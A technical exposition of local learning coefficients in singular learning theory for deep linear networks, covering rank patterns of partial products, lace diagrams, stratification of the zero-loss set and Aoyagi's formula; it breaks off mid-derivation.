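# Local Learning Coefficients of Deep Linear Networks and Their Dependence on the Ranks of Partial Products

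## What does a learning coefficient measure at a solution of a deep linear network?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. Layer k of its N layers multiplies its input by a d_k × d_{k−1} matrix W_k, so the network computes the linear map x ↦ W_N···W_1 x. A single matrix could compute the same map, but many different weight tuples W = (W_1, …, W_N) have the same product. The tuples with a given product form a set with crossings and pieces of different dimension. Researchers use deep linear networks as a model case for ordinary neural networks, whose weights are also redundant but whose geometry is much harder to work out.

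The local learning coefficient of such a tuple measures how much room there is around it for other weights that fit almost as well. The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced a global version in singular learning theory, his theory of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

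### The regression task and its zero-loss set

The setting here is the one that Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use to test sampling algorithms. Inputs x come from a distribution q(x). The output to be learned is Bx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, where B is a fixed d_N × d_0 matrix. The population loss, meaning the loss averaged over all possible data, is

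L(W) = ∫ ‖W_N···W_1 x − Bx‖² q(x) dx.

This is the expected negative log-likelihood, up to an additive constant and a factor of 1/(2σ²). If the rank of B is at most the width of the narrowest layer, some weights bring the loss to zero. The zero-loss set consists of all such weights.

The input distribution turns out to matter very little. Write Δ = W_N···W_1 − B for the error matrix and M for the second-moment matrix of the inputs, the average of xxᵀ. Then L(W) = tr(ΔMΔᵀ), and if μ_min and μ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M,

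μ_min ‖Δ‖² ≤ L(W) ≤ μ_max ‖Δ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. When M is invertible, μ_min is positive. The loss L and the simpler function

K(W) = ‖W_N···W_1 − B‖²

then vanish at the same weights, and elsewhere their ratio stays between two positive constants. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves the same kind of two-sided bound for any error that is a polynomial in the inputs. Since the learning coefficient is an exponent, constant factors do not affect it, and K can stand in for L. If M is not invertible the replacement fails: a nonzero Δ can then send every input that actually occurs to zero, and the zero-loss set contains weights whose product is not B.

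With one layer, K(W) = ‖W_1 − B‖² and the only solution is W_1 = B. With two or more layers, no solution is isolated. Multiplying one layer by a number t and dividing the next by t leaves the product unchanged, so a curve of solutions runs through W. If both layers are zero, this rescaling has no effect, but then B = 0 and either layer can vary freely while the other stays zero. The smallest example has two layers of width one, with weights a and b, and K = (ab − B)². Its zero-loss set is a hyperbola when B ≠ 0 and the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, when B = 0.

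### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Take a solution W and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball with K ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ = λ(W) is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in terms of information. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the region of acceptable weights.

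At a non-degenerate minimum in D parameters, the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) is invertible. The loss near this minimum is approximately quadratic, and the region K ≤ ε is close to an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so λ = D/2 and m = 1. The curvature affects only the constant c, which is proportional to (det H)^(−1/2). A one-layer network has this kind of minimum, with λ = d_0 d_1/2. For deeper networks, det H is zero at every solution, and the Hessian alone does not determine how the volume shrinks.

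Two functions of two variables show the difference. For x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For (xy)², restricted to the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, the region is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of the axes with area 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. This second function is the loss of the width-one network above with target B = 0. Near a point on only one axis, the region is a strip of width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. In this example, the crossing of the axes at the origin changes only the multiplicity.

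The ball must be small enough to exclude more degenerate solutions. Otherwise, the volume near such a solution dominates as ε goes to zero, and the exponent describes that solution instead of the ball's centre. Lau and colleagues assume that no minimiser in the ball is more degenerate than its centre. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), an economics paper about how beliefs form, instead takes ε to zero first and then the radius.

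Every point of the zero-loss set computes the same map x ↦ Bx, so any difference in λ between two points comes from how the weights represent that map, not from the complexity of what the network has learned. Lau and colleagues make a similar point with the one-parameter model w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x), where f_1 is the identity and f_2 is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 where the model computes f_1 and only 1/16 where it computes f_2, although f_2 is the more complicated function.

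### Why the exponent matters

In Bayesian statistics the free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, assigns to n data points. Restricted to a small ball around a solution W, it has the expansion

F_n = n L_n(W) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

in which L_n is now the average negative log-likelihood on the data and the last term stays bounded in probability. The volume law explains the middle terms. With n data points the likelihood hardly distinguishes weights whose loss is below about 1/n, and it all but rules out weights far above that level. The integral over the ball is therefore of the order of V(1/n), which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives the two terms. In a regular model λ log n becomes (D/2) log n, the usual penalty for having D parameters.

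The same calculation shows which of several equally well-fitting solutions the posterior favours. Jin proves, for a compact parameter set and a smooth positive prior, that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ. In Jin's running example, an agent explains a poor career by ability q and circumstances c, with loss ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²] for a constant d between 0 and 1. The loss vanishes on the line q = 0, where λ = 1/2, and at the single point q = c = d, where λ = 1. The posterior odds in favour of the line therefore grow like √n.

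Researchers also estimate the coefficient in trained networks by sampling weights near the trained solution. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, after training with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. Others have tracked the estimate during the training of language models, and *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to networks that solve physical equations. In nearly all of these cases, nobody knows the true value. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the only known general method besides statistical estimation is a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that is infeasible for most networks. Deep linear networks are an exception because their true value can be known, even when they are large.

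### Two equivalent definitions

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold and define it as the largest s_0 such that K^(−s) has a finite integral near W for every s < s_0. This definition gives the same λ as the volume law. If we group the weights by their loss, the integral of K^(−s) becomes ∫ ε^(−s) dV(ε), which by the volume law behaves like ∫ ε^(λ−s−1)(−log ε)^(m−1) dε. Near ε = 0, this is finite exactly when s < λ.

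The other definition also recovers the multiplicity. Consider the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(W′)^z dW′,

with W′ running over a small ball around W. The same grouping gives a leading part proportional to

∫₀¹ ε^(z+λ−1)(−log ε)^(m−1) dε = (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m.

So the largest pole of ζ lies at z = −λ and has order m. In *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) credit a 1970 paper by Michael Atiyah with the result that ζ extends beyond the region where the integral converges.

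Atiyah's proof and the proof that λ is rational both use resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem provides new coordinates u, in finitely many patches, in which K is a monomial u_1^(2k_1)···u_D^(2k_D) times a nonzero factor, and the volume element is multiplied by |u_1^(h_1)···u_D^(h_D)|. Integrating one coordinate at a time then gives λ as the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches, and m as the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. The function (xy)² is already a monomial, with both ratios equal to 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x² + y², the substitution x = u, y = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

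Two points of convention in the mathematical literature can mislead readers. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) and *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) define the threshold for a system of equations instead of for the sum of their squares, which doubles the number. Real and complex thresholds also differ. Over the complex numbers, the threshold of a single polynomial never exceeds 1, whereas x² + y² + z² has real threshold 3/2.

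### Three general facts

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi collect three properties that hold for a much wider class of losses than those of deep linear networks. The first is that the global learning coefficient, the exponent for the volume of all nearly optimal weights in a bounded region, equals the smallest local coefficient on the zero-loss set, provided this minimum occurs at a point in the region's interior. This holds because finitely many small balls cover the solutions in the region. The total volume of nearly optimal weights is at least the volume within any one ball and at most the sum over all the balls, so the ball in which this volume shrinks most slowly determines the exponent.

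λ cannot jump up at a limit point. If solutions W⁽¹⁾, W⁽²⁾, … converge to W, then λ(W) is at most the limit of their coefficients, when that limit exists. Any ball around W contains small balls around all the later points of the sequence, so there is at least as much nearly optimal volume near W as near each of them. But λ can drop at the limit. Lau and colleagues use x²y⁴ as an example of a function with λ = 1/4 at the origin. At the other points of the line x = 0, it behaves like a multiple of x², so λ = 1/2 there. These statements apply when the loss is fixed and only the point moves. Jaudon warns that real thresholds lack the corresponding property when the function itself varies. For instance, x² + y² + z² + tz has threshold 3/2 at the origin for t = 0 and 1 for every other t.

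The third property is that λ(W) is at most half the local codimension. The zero-loss set is a union of irreducible pieces, called components, and the local codimension c is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest component through W. Close to W there are points where this component is smooth and that lie on no other component. Since K is never negative, its first derivatives vanish at such a point, and K grows at most like the squared distance from the component. The region K ≤ ε therefore contains a tube around the component with radius proportional to √ε. The tube is thin in c directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(c/2), which gives λ ≤ c/2 at the smooth point. Because λ is no larger at W than at points close enough to W, the bound also holds at W. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, quotes a version of the bound from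 Watanabe's 2009 textbook and notes that most points of a zero-loss set are smooth.

λ can be strictly less than c/2. At the origin, x²y⁴ has c = 1 but λ = 1/4, because the loss grows only as the fourth power across the line y = 0. Equality holds where the loss grows quadratically in every direction across the component. Graziani proves a precise version of this. If the derivative of the map from weights to functions has constant rank k near a solution, suitable coordinates make the loss comparable to a sum of k squares, so λ = k/2 and m = 1. In the width-one network with B ≠ 0, the derivative of ab has rank 1 along the whole hyperbola, so λ = 1/2 there. When B = 0, the derivative vanishes at the crossing and the argument does not apply, although direct calculation still gives λ = c/2 = 1/2.

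For wider networks, a symmetry reduces the number of points that need such a calculation. A smooth invertible change of coordinates alters volumes by at most a constant factor, so it does not change λ or m. Choosing a new basis in each hidden layer is one such change. It replaces W_k by P_k W_k P_{k−1}^(−1) for invertible matrices P_k, with P_0 and P_N equal to the identity. The inner matrices cancel in the product, so K does not change. All solutions related in this way have the same coefficient and the same rank for every partial product W_j···W_{i+1} of consecutive layers.

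## How do the ranks of partial products divide the zero-loss set?

For a weight tuple W, let r_ij be the rank of the partial product W_j···W_{i+1}, which maps layer i to layer j. The table of these ranks is the rank pattern of W. By convention, its diagonal entries r_ii are the widths d_i. The corner entry r_0N is the rank of the whole product, so it equals r = rank B at every solution. For given widths there are finitely many rank patterns, so they divide the zero-loss set into finitely many classes. The learning coefficient is constant on each class.

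### Changes of basis

Letting P_0 and P_N also be any invertible matrices extends the changes of basis W_k ↦ P_k W_k P_{k−1}^(−1) to the input and output layers. Each partial product W_j···W_{i+1} then becomes P_j (W_j···W_{i+1}) P_i^(−1), which has the same rank, and the whole product becomes P_N B P_0^(−1).

Conversely, any two weight tuples with the same rank pattern differ only by a change of basis of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi obtain this from Gabriel's theorem, a classification of certain systems of vector spaces and linear maps. The result requires that the bases of the input and output layers be allowed to change too. For example, if W_2 = 0 and W_1 is a 2×2 matrix of rank one, a change of basis in the hidden layer replaces W_1 by P_1W_1, which has the same kernel. Reaching a rank-one matrix with a different kernel therefore takes a change of basis in the input layer.

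Two solutions for the same target B have the same λ and the same multiplicity if they have the same rank pattern. The change of basis that carries one to the other satisfies P_N B P_0^(−1) = B, so it turns the error matrix Δ into P_N Δ P_0^(−1). This changes ‖Δ‖² by at most a constant factor in either direction, which leaves λ and the multiplicity unchanged.

### Lace diagrams

A picture of dots and lines makes the rank patterns easier to handle. Column k has d_k dots, one for each basis vector of layer k. A line from a dot in column k−1 to a dot in column k means that W_k maps the first basis vector to the second. If a dot has no line to its right, the next matrix maps that basis vector to zero. Each dot has at most one line on each side, so the lines link up into separate segments. An isolated dot counts as a segment too. Mathematicians call the picture a lace diagram. Here is one for two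 layers of width two:

```
column     0       1       2

           ●───────●       ●
           ●       ●───────●
```

In this diagram, W_1 keeps the first basis vector and maps the second to zero, while W_2 does the opposite. Both matrices have rank one, and their product is zero.

Every weight tuple takes this form in suitable bases. Let m_ij be the number of segments that start in column i and end in column j. A segment adds one to the rank of W_j···W_{i+1} exactly when it covers both column i and column j. So r_ij is the number of segments that start in column i or earlier and end in column j or later. Of these segments, r_{i,j+1} continue past column j, so the difference r_ij − r_{i,j+1} counts those that end exactly there. The same difference with i − 1 in place of i counts the ones among them that began before column i. Taking these away and collecting the terms by sign gives

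m_ij = (r_ij + r_{i−1,j+1}) − (r_{i,j+1} + r_{i−1,j}).

Entries with indices outside 0 to N count as zero. The ranks thus determine the diagram up to the order of the dots within each column, so weights with equal rank patterns are related by a change of basis.

A table of non-negative whole numbers with the widths on its diagonal is the rank pattern of some weight tuple exactly when every m_ij is non-negative. If the counts are non-negative, one can draw the diagram and read off matrices of zeros and ones with the required ranks. In a hidden layer j, the condition m_jj ≥ 0 is Sylvester's inequality,

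rank(W_{j+1}W_j) ≥ rank W_{j+1} + rank W_j − d_j.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give an example with widths 5, 6, 5 and 6, where W_2 has rank 3 and W_3 has rank 4. The layer between these two matrices has width 5, so the rank of W_3W_2 is at least 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Setting r_13 = 1 in the table would give m_22 = 5 − 4 − 3 + 1 = −1, and no weights have such a pattern.

For a fixed target, the ranks of the individual layers determine the whole rank pattern when there are two layers, but not when there are three. For example, three layers of width two, each of rank one, whose product is zero have three possible rank patterns: W_2W_1 and W_3W_2 are both zero, only W_2W_1 is zero, or only W_3W_2 is zero. They cannot both be nonzero, because the count m_12 would then be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

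### Strata and their closures

The solutions with a given rank pattern form a stratum. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024), in *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, show that every stratum is a smooth manifold and derive its tangent and normal directions at each point. They interpret the segments as flows of information. Segments that start in column 0 carry information from the input, but only those that reach column N deliver it to the output. The other segments are unused capacity, which later training may use.

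A stratum can consist of several disconnected pieces. If all layers have width d and B is invertible, then every layer must be invertible, and all solutions lie in one stratum. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya point out that this stratum has 2^(N−1) pieces, because the determinants of all layers but one can have either sign. For d = 1 and N = 2, the pieces are the two branches of the hyperbola ab = B.

In a later conference paper, *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* (2026), Shewchuk and Bhattacharya prove that one stratum lies in the closure of another exactly when each rank of the first is at most the corresponding rank of the second. If any rank of the first is larger, the first does not meet the closure of the second. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi credit Abeasis and Del Fra (1980) with the corresponding theorem for tuples whose product is not fixed.

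One direction of the proof holds because the rank of a matrix can drop in a limit but cannot rise. A matrix has rank at most s when all its minors of size s + 1 vanish, and minors are continuous functions of the entries. The other direction requires showing that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can turn the smaller pattern into the larger one without leaving the zero-loss set.

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya build this route by changing one matrix at a time. If one segment ends in column k and another starts in column k + 1, a small change to W_{k+1} connects them. Two overlapping segments can also swap ends, so segments from h to k and from i to l, where h < i ≤ k < l, become a long segment from h to l and a short one from i to k. Each move raises some ranks and lowers none. The whole product stays the same unless the new long segment runs from the input to the output, in which case r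 increases.

The three-layer example shows why swaps are necessary. When W_2W_1 and W_3W_2 are both zero, the diagram has a segment from column 0 to column 1 and another from column 1 to column 2. Swapping their ends gives a segment from column 0 to column 2 and an isolated dot in column 1. This raises the rank of W_2W_1 from zero to one without changing the rank of any layer.

It remains to show that a sequence of moves always exists when one pattern is at least as large as another in every entry. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya describe this purely combinatorial problem as the hardest part of the proof. Their algorithm starts from the larger pattern and finds the moves in reverse order.

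In the smallest pattern in this ordering, every partial product has rank r, and the stratum with this pattern lies in the closure of every other stratum. A pattern is maximal if no other pattern with the same widths and the same r is at least as large in every entry. The components of the zero-loss set are the closures of the strata with maximal patterns. Corollary 4.4 of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi has "minimal" here, but under their ordering it must be "maximal". For the target B = 0, the smallest pattern's stratum is the single point where all weights are zero, which is not a component when there are two or more layers.

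The zero-loss set can be smooth even when it contains several strata. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that it is smooth and has only one component if r equals the smallest width. With widths 1, 2, 2 and a nonzero target, for example, r is 1, the smallest width, but W_2 can have rank one or two.

### The codimension of a stratum

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also give a formula for the size of a stratum. It counts pairs of segments, one from column a to column b and one from column u to column v, that satisfy a < u ≤ b + 1 ≤ v. These are exactly the pairs that a move can connect or swap. The codimension of the stratum, meaning the number of weights minus the stratum's dimension, is

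r(d_0 + d_N − r) + Σ m_ab m_uv,

where the sum runs over all a, b, u, v with a < u ≤ b + 1 ≤ v. The sum alone is the codimension of the set of all weight tuples with this rank pattern, whatever their product. Fixing the product to be B costs a further r(d_0 + d_N − r) dimensions, because this is the dimension of the set of d_N × d_0 matrices of rank r.

One of Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's examples has widths 4, 6 and 5 and a target of rank one, so the network has 54 weights. In the smallest stratum, both layers have rank one. The diagram then has one full-length segment and three isolated dots in column 0, five in column 1 and four in column 2. Isolated dots in neighbouring columns can connect, which gives 3·5 + 5·4 = 35 pairs. The other term in the codimension is 1·(4 + 5 − 1) = 8. The codimension is therefore 43 and the dimension is 54 − 43 = 11, which matches the value Shewchuk and Bhattacharya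 list. The zero-loss set has 17 strata, three of them with maximal patterns. In these three, the ranks of W_1 and W_2 are 2 and 5, 3 and 4, or 4 and 3, and the dimensions are 34, 35 and 34, respectively.

Segments of full length never belong to a pair in the sum, because no segment starts before them or ends after them. Removing all r of them leaves the sum unchanged, lowers every width by r and makes the product zero. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use this step to reduce a target of any rank to a zero target in a narrower network.

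### Two layers of width two

Among networks whose layers all have the same width, the smallest example with components of different dimensions has two 2×2 layers and the target B = 0. The product W_2W_1 is zero when the image of W_1 lies in the kernel of W_2, so the two ranks can add up to at most 2. This leaves six strata in a weight space of dimension 8:

| rank W_1, rank W_2 | Dimension | Codimension | Other strata whose closure contains it |
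|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 8 | all five |
| (1,0) | 3 | 5 | (1,1) and (2,0) |
| (0,1) | 3 | 5 | (1,1) and (0,2) |
| (1,1) | 5 | 3 | none |
| (2,0) | 4 | 4 | none |
| (0,2) | 4 | 4 | none |

The lace diagram drawn earlier belongs to the stratum (1,1). Three pairs of its segments satisfy the condition in the formula, so the codimension is 3. A direct count gives the same result. The 2×2 matrices of rank one form a set of dimension 3. If W_1 has rank one, W_2 must vanish on a line, which leaves two free parameters, so the codimension is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3.

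Three strata have maximal patterns, so the zero-loss set has three components. The closure of (2,0) is the set where W_2 = 0, and the closure of (0,2) is the set where W_1 = 0. Both have codimension 4. The closure of (1,1) has codimension 3 and consists of all pairs of singular matrices whose product is zero. In *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, Koncki and Rimányi (2025) call this largest component the "main reason" two 2×2 matrices multiply to zero.

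A solution can lie on several components. If W_2 = 0 and W_1 has rank one, a small change to W_1 can make it invertible, while a small change to W_2 can instead raise its rank to one and keep the product zero. The point therefore lies on a component of codimension 4 and on the component of codimension 3. Its local codimension is 3, because the largest component through a point determines its local codimension. The local codimension is 4 only on the strata (2,0) and (0,2), so the general upper bound on λ is weaker there than at the other solutions.

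For widths 2, 2, 2, these six patterns are the complete list only when the product is zero. Four more patterns have a nonzero product, which has rank one in three of them and rank two in the other. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi present the six as the complete list for these widths.

### Equal widths

If all layers have the same width d and their product has rank r, the layers together lose d − r of the d dimensions. Each component corresponds to one way of distributing these lost dimensions over the layers.

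This follows from the lace diagram. Columns k−1 and k both have d dots, so the same number of dots in each column lack a line to the other. The dots therefore fit in d rows with every line horizontal. Each row then spans all the columns, with zero or more cuts. Exactly r rows have no cuts, because r is the number of full-length segments, and the other d − r rows each have at least one.

Suppose that a row has two or more cuts. Restoring the line at one of them raises the rank of that layer and lowers no other rank. The row still has a cut, so the rank of the whole product stays at r. The original pattern was therefore not maximal. In a maximal pattern, each of the d − r rows has exactly one cut. Let n_k be the number of cuts in layer k. Then

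n_1 + … + n_N = d − r and r_ij = d − (n_{i+1} + … + n_j),

because the rank of a partial product is the number of rows without a cut between columns i and j.

Conversely, every choice of non-negative whole numbers n_k with this sum gives a maximal pattern. If such a pattern were not maximal, it would be strictly smaller than some maximal pattern, which also has one cut in each of d − r rows. Every layer would then have at least as many cuts in the smaller pattern as in the larger one. Since both have d − r cuts in total, they would have the same number of cuts in every layer, and the two patterns would be the same.

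For the codimension, note that a cut in layer k leaves a segment from column 0 to column k−1 and another from column k to column N. A left-hand segment from a cut in layer k and a right-hand segment from a cut in layer j satisfy the condition in the codimension formula exactly when j ≤ k. No other pairs do. The sum is therefore

Σ_{j≤k} n_j n_k = ½[(n_1 + … + n_N)² + Σ n_k²] = ½[(d − r)² + Σ n_k²],

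and the component has codimension

r(2d − r) + ½[(d − r)² + Σ n_k²].

Tian (2026), in *Small-ball asymptotics of Gaussian matrix products*, derives the case r = 0 one layer at a time, without lace diagrams. The same argument works for any r. After the first k−1 layers, the image of the product has dimension s = d − (n_1 + … + n_{k−1}). On this image, W_k acts as a d × s matrix that must have rank s − n_k. Matrices of this size and rank have codimension n_k(d − s + n_k) = n_k(n_1 + … + n_k). The rest of W_k is unconstrained. Adding these codimensions over all layers gives the same sum as before.

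For two layers of width two and product zero, the possible losses (n_1, n_2) are (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0), and the formula again gives codimensions 3, 4 and 4. Two layers of width three and product zero have four components. The two with losses (1,2) and (2,1) have codimension 7, and the two where one layer is zero have codimension 9. Four layers of width two have ten components when the product is zero. Six have the loss divided between two layers and codimension 3, and the other four have one layer equal to zero and codimension 4. If the target has rank one instead, only one dimension is lost, and each of the four components has codimension 3 + ½(1 + 1) = 4.

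### Unequal widths

When the widths differ, the number of components depends on the order of the layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi compare two networks whose weight matrices have product zero. With widths 2, 3, 2, the zero-loss set has two components, both of codimension 4. With widths 2, 2, 3, it has two components of codimension 4 and a third, W_2 = 0, of codimension 6. They prove that the codimension and number of the largest components never depend on the order.

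The argument with horizontal rows still works if the widths never decrease from input to output, although wider layers then add rows that start later. For other orders of widths, a diagram with only horizontal lines may not exist if the columns stay aligned. Koncki and Rimányi handle the largest components by shifting the columns up or down before drawing the lines. For widths 2, 3, 2, 3 and product zero, they find three largest components of codimension 4. In one of them, W_3 and W_2W_1 both have rank at most one, even though W_1 and W_2 can each have full rank. Koncki and Rimányi leave open how to describe all components for arbitrary widths, including the smaller ones.

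## What is the smallest learning coefficient on the zero-loss set?

The smallest stratum, where every partial product has rank r, lies in the closure of every other stratum. Since λ at a limit point of a stratum is no larger than on the stratum itself, λ takes its minimum on the smallest stratum, and this minimum is the global learning coefficient.

Miki Aoyagi calculated this value for any number of layers and any widths in *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units* (2024). The formula equals half the codimension of the zero-loss set, though it looks more complicated, where the codimension of the set is that of its largest components.

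### Aoyagi's theorem

Subtract r from every width to get the reduced widths δ_i = d_i − r, and sort them so that δ_(0) ≤ δ_(1) ≤ … ≤ δ_(N). Only the smaller ones enter the formula. Let ℓ be the largest index for which

δ_(0) + δ_(1) + … + δ_(ℓ) ≥ ℓ δ_(ℓ),

and let S be the sum on the left for this ℓ. The rule selects the ℓ + 1 reduced widths in the sum. Every selected δ satisfies ℓδ ≤ S, and every other δ satisfies ℓδ > S. Now round S/ℓ up to a whole number t and set a = S − ℓ(t − 1), which lies between 1 and ℓ. Then

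λ = ½ r(d_0 + d_N − r) + ¼ [S²/ℓ + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ − Σ δ_(i)²],

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where the sum runs over the selected reduced widths.

One example from Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi is a network with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 and target B = 0. The first four widths add up to 31, which is at least 3·9 = 27. Adding the fifth gives 43, which is less than 4·12 = 48. So ℓ = 3, S = 31, t = 11 and a = 1. The formula gives λ = ¼(961/3 + 2/3 − 243) = 19.5 and m = 3. With the widths in this order, the network has 441 weights, so a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 441/2 = 220.5. Widening the last two layers adds weights but leaves λ at 19.5.

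If r equals the smallest width, then δ_(0) = 0, the bracketed term is zero and m = 1. The zero-loss set is smooth in this case. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives an example with widths 3, 3 and 4 and r = 3, where λ = ½·3·(3 + 4 − 3) = 6. This is half the number of entries in B, although the network has 21 weights.

Two later restatements of the selection rule contain slips. Hitchcock and Hoogland require S < ℓδ only for the largest δ left out. For reduced widths 3, 4, 5 and 20, their version accepts both the correct set {3, 4, 5}, which gives λ = 5.5 for B = 0, and the set {3, 4}, which would give λ = 6. Their experiments are unaffected because all their layers have the same width, so the rule selects every layer. Theorem 7.10 of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi uses the original widths for the selection instead of the reduced ones. For widths 3, 3 and 6 and r = 2, this gives a codimension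 of 14 instead of the correct 15.

In the 2025 paper, Aoyagi adds a bias vector to each layer. Biases from earlier layers pass through the later matrices, so all the biases together shift the output by a single vector with d_N entries. A change of variables makes its entries free coordinates. The loss is then comparable to K plus d_N squares, each of which adds ½ to λ, so λ increases by d_N/2 and the multiplicity stays the same.

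### From two layers to many

Statisticians know the two-layer network as reduced-rank regression, a linear regression with several outputs in which the coefficient matrix W_2W_1 has rank at most d_1. Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated its λ and m in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005). Kurumadani recovers some of these values by a different method and notes that Aoyagi and Watanabe's result covers all widths and ranks.

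These values are useful in model selection, where the hidden width is chosen from data. The penalty λ log n depends on the rank of the true matrix, which is unknown. Estimating the rank first does not solve the problem, because λ is not a continuous function of B. With widths 10, 10 and 10, for example, λ is 37.5 for B = 0 and 50 for an invertible B, however small its entries. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) instead averages the approximations for the different possible ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

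The step to many layers took almost two decades. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, has a report on the grant behind the work, *機械学習理論における特異空間の幾何学的構造とその応用*, in which Aoyagi calls the 2024 theorem the first result for many layers. KAKEN also lists a 2022 Japanese report by Aoyagi and four co-authors on the learning coefficients of deep linear networks.

### How blow-ups produce the coefficient

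The proof resolves the singularities of K by repeated blow-ups. A blow-up replaces a group of variables with a common scale times new variables, as the substitution x = u, y = uv did for x² + y². A two-layer network with target B = 0 shows how this works.

Near the origin, let u be the entry of W_1 with the largest absolute value, and write W_1 = uW_1′. After reordering rows and columns, W_1′ has a 1 in its top-left corner, and all its other entries lie between −1 and 1. The volume element gains a factor |u|^(d_0d_1−1), and K becomes u²‖W_2W_1′‖². Row and column operations can clear the rest of the first row and first column of W_1′. What remains is the 1 in the corner and a block C with d_1 − 1 rows and d_0 − 1 columns. The row operations are a change of basis in the hidden layer, which W_2 absorbs. The column operations change K by at most a constant factor. Up to such a factor,

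K = u² (‖v‖² + ‖VC‖²),

where v is the first column of the new W_2 and V consists of its other columns.

The next blow-up scales v and C together by a new variable w, which factors w² out of K. These two blocks have n = d_2 + (d_1 − 1)(d_0 − 1) entries, so the volume element gains a factor |w|^(n − 1). If the largest entry was in v, the rest of K is now bounded away from zero and this patch is finished. If it was in C, the same row and column operations split off another column of W_2, and the procedure continues with a smaller block.

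Each new variable enters K as a square, so its ratio in the resolution formula is half the number of entries that it scales. After j columns have split off, this ratio is

½ [j d_2 + (d_1 − j)(d_0 − j)].

The coefficient λ is the smallest of these numbers for j from 0 to min(d_0, d_1). The multiplicity is the number of values of j that attain this minimum, because the variables for neighbouring values of j occur together in one patch.

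The bracket is also the codimension of the set of solutions in which W_1 has rank j. The matrices W_1 of rank j have codimension (d_1 − j)(d_0 − j), and W_2 must vanish on the j-dimensional image of W_1, which imposes another j d_2 conditions. So λ is half the smallest such codimension. For widths 2, 2 and 2, the brackets are 4, 3 and 4, which match the codimensions of the three components found earlier, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

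With three layers of 10 neurons (N = 2), only j = 5 gives the minimum, so m = 1. With width 9, j = 4 and j = 5 both give the minimum codimension of 61, so λ = 30.5 and m = 2. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) explains the multiplicity of a graph-attention model by the same kind of tie. In the two-layer problem behind that model, the input and output have equal width and the hidden layer is no wider, so two neighbouring ranks tie for the minimum exactly when d_1 − r is odd.

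A nonzero target leads back to the case B = 0. Take a solution in the smallest stratum and choose bases in which each W_k has an r × r identity block in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The corner blocks of all nearby weights are still invertible. Changes of basis in the hidden layers can therefore clear the entries below the corner block in every layer except the last. In suitable coordinates, K is then comparable to

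a sum of r(d_0 + d_N − r) squares + ‖C_N···C_1‖²,

where each C_k is a free matrix with δ_k rows and δ_{k−1} columns. The squares involve the corner block of the product and the blocks beside and below it. Each square adds ½ to λ and leaves m unchanged, which accounts for the first term in Aoyagi's formula. The remaining term is the loss of a narrower network with target zero.

With three or more layers, the vector v is a product of matrices and a vector, so it needs further blow-ups. Aoyagi's 2024 proof constructs a resolution for any number of layers. The selection rule reflects the last step, where λ is the smallest of the ratios.

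### Half the codimension

For losses in general, half the codimension of the zero-loss set is only an upper bound on the global coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that deep linear networks always attain this bound:

λ = ½ codim {W : W_N···W_1 = B}.

They call the networks "mildly singular" for this reason. In their proof, they calculate the codimension separately and show that it agrees with Aoyagi's formula, so the proof relies on Aoyagi's resolution and is not an independent derivation of λ.

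The calculation of the codimension also explains where ℓ, t and a come from. Suppose first that B = 0 and that the widths never decrease from input to output. As with equal widths, the layers together must lose all δ_(0) dimensions of the narrowest layer. If layer k loses e_k of them, the codimension is

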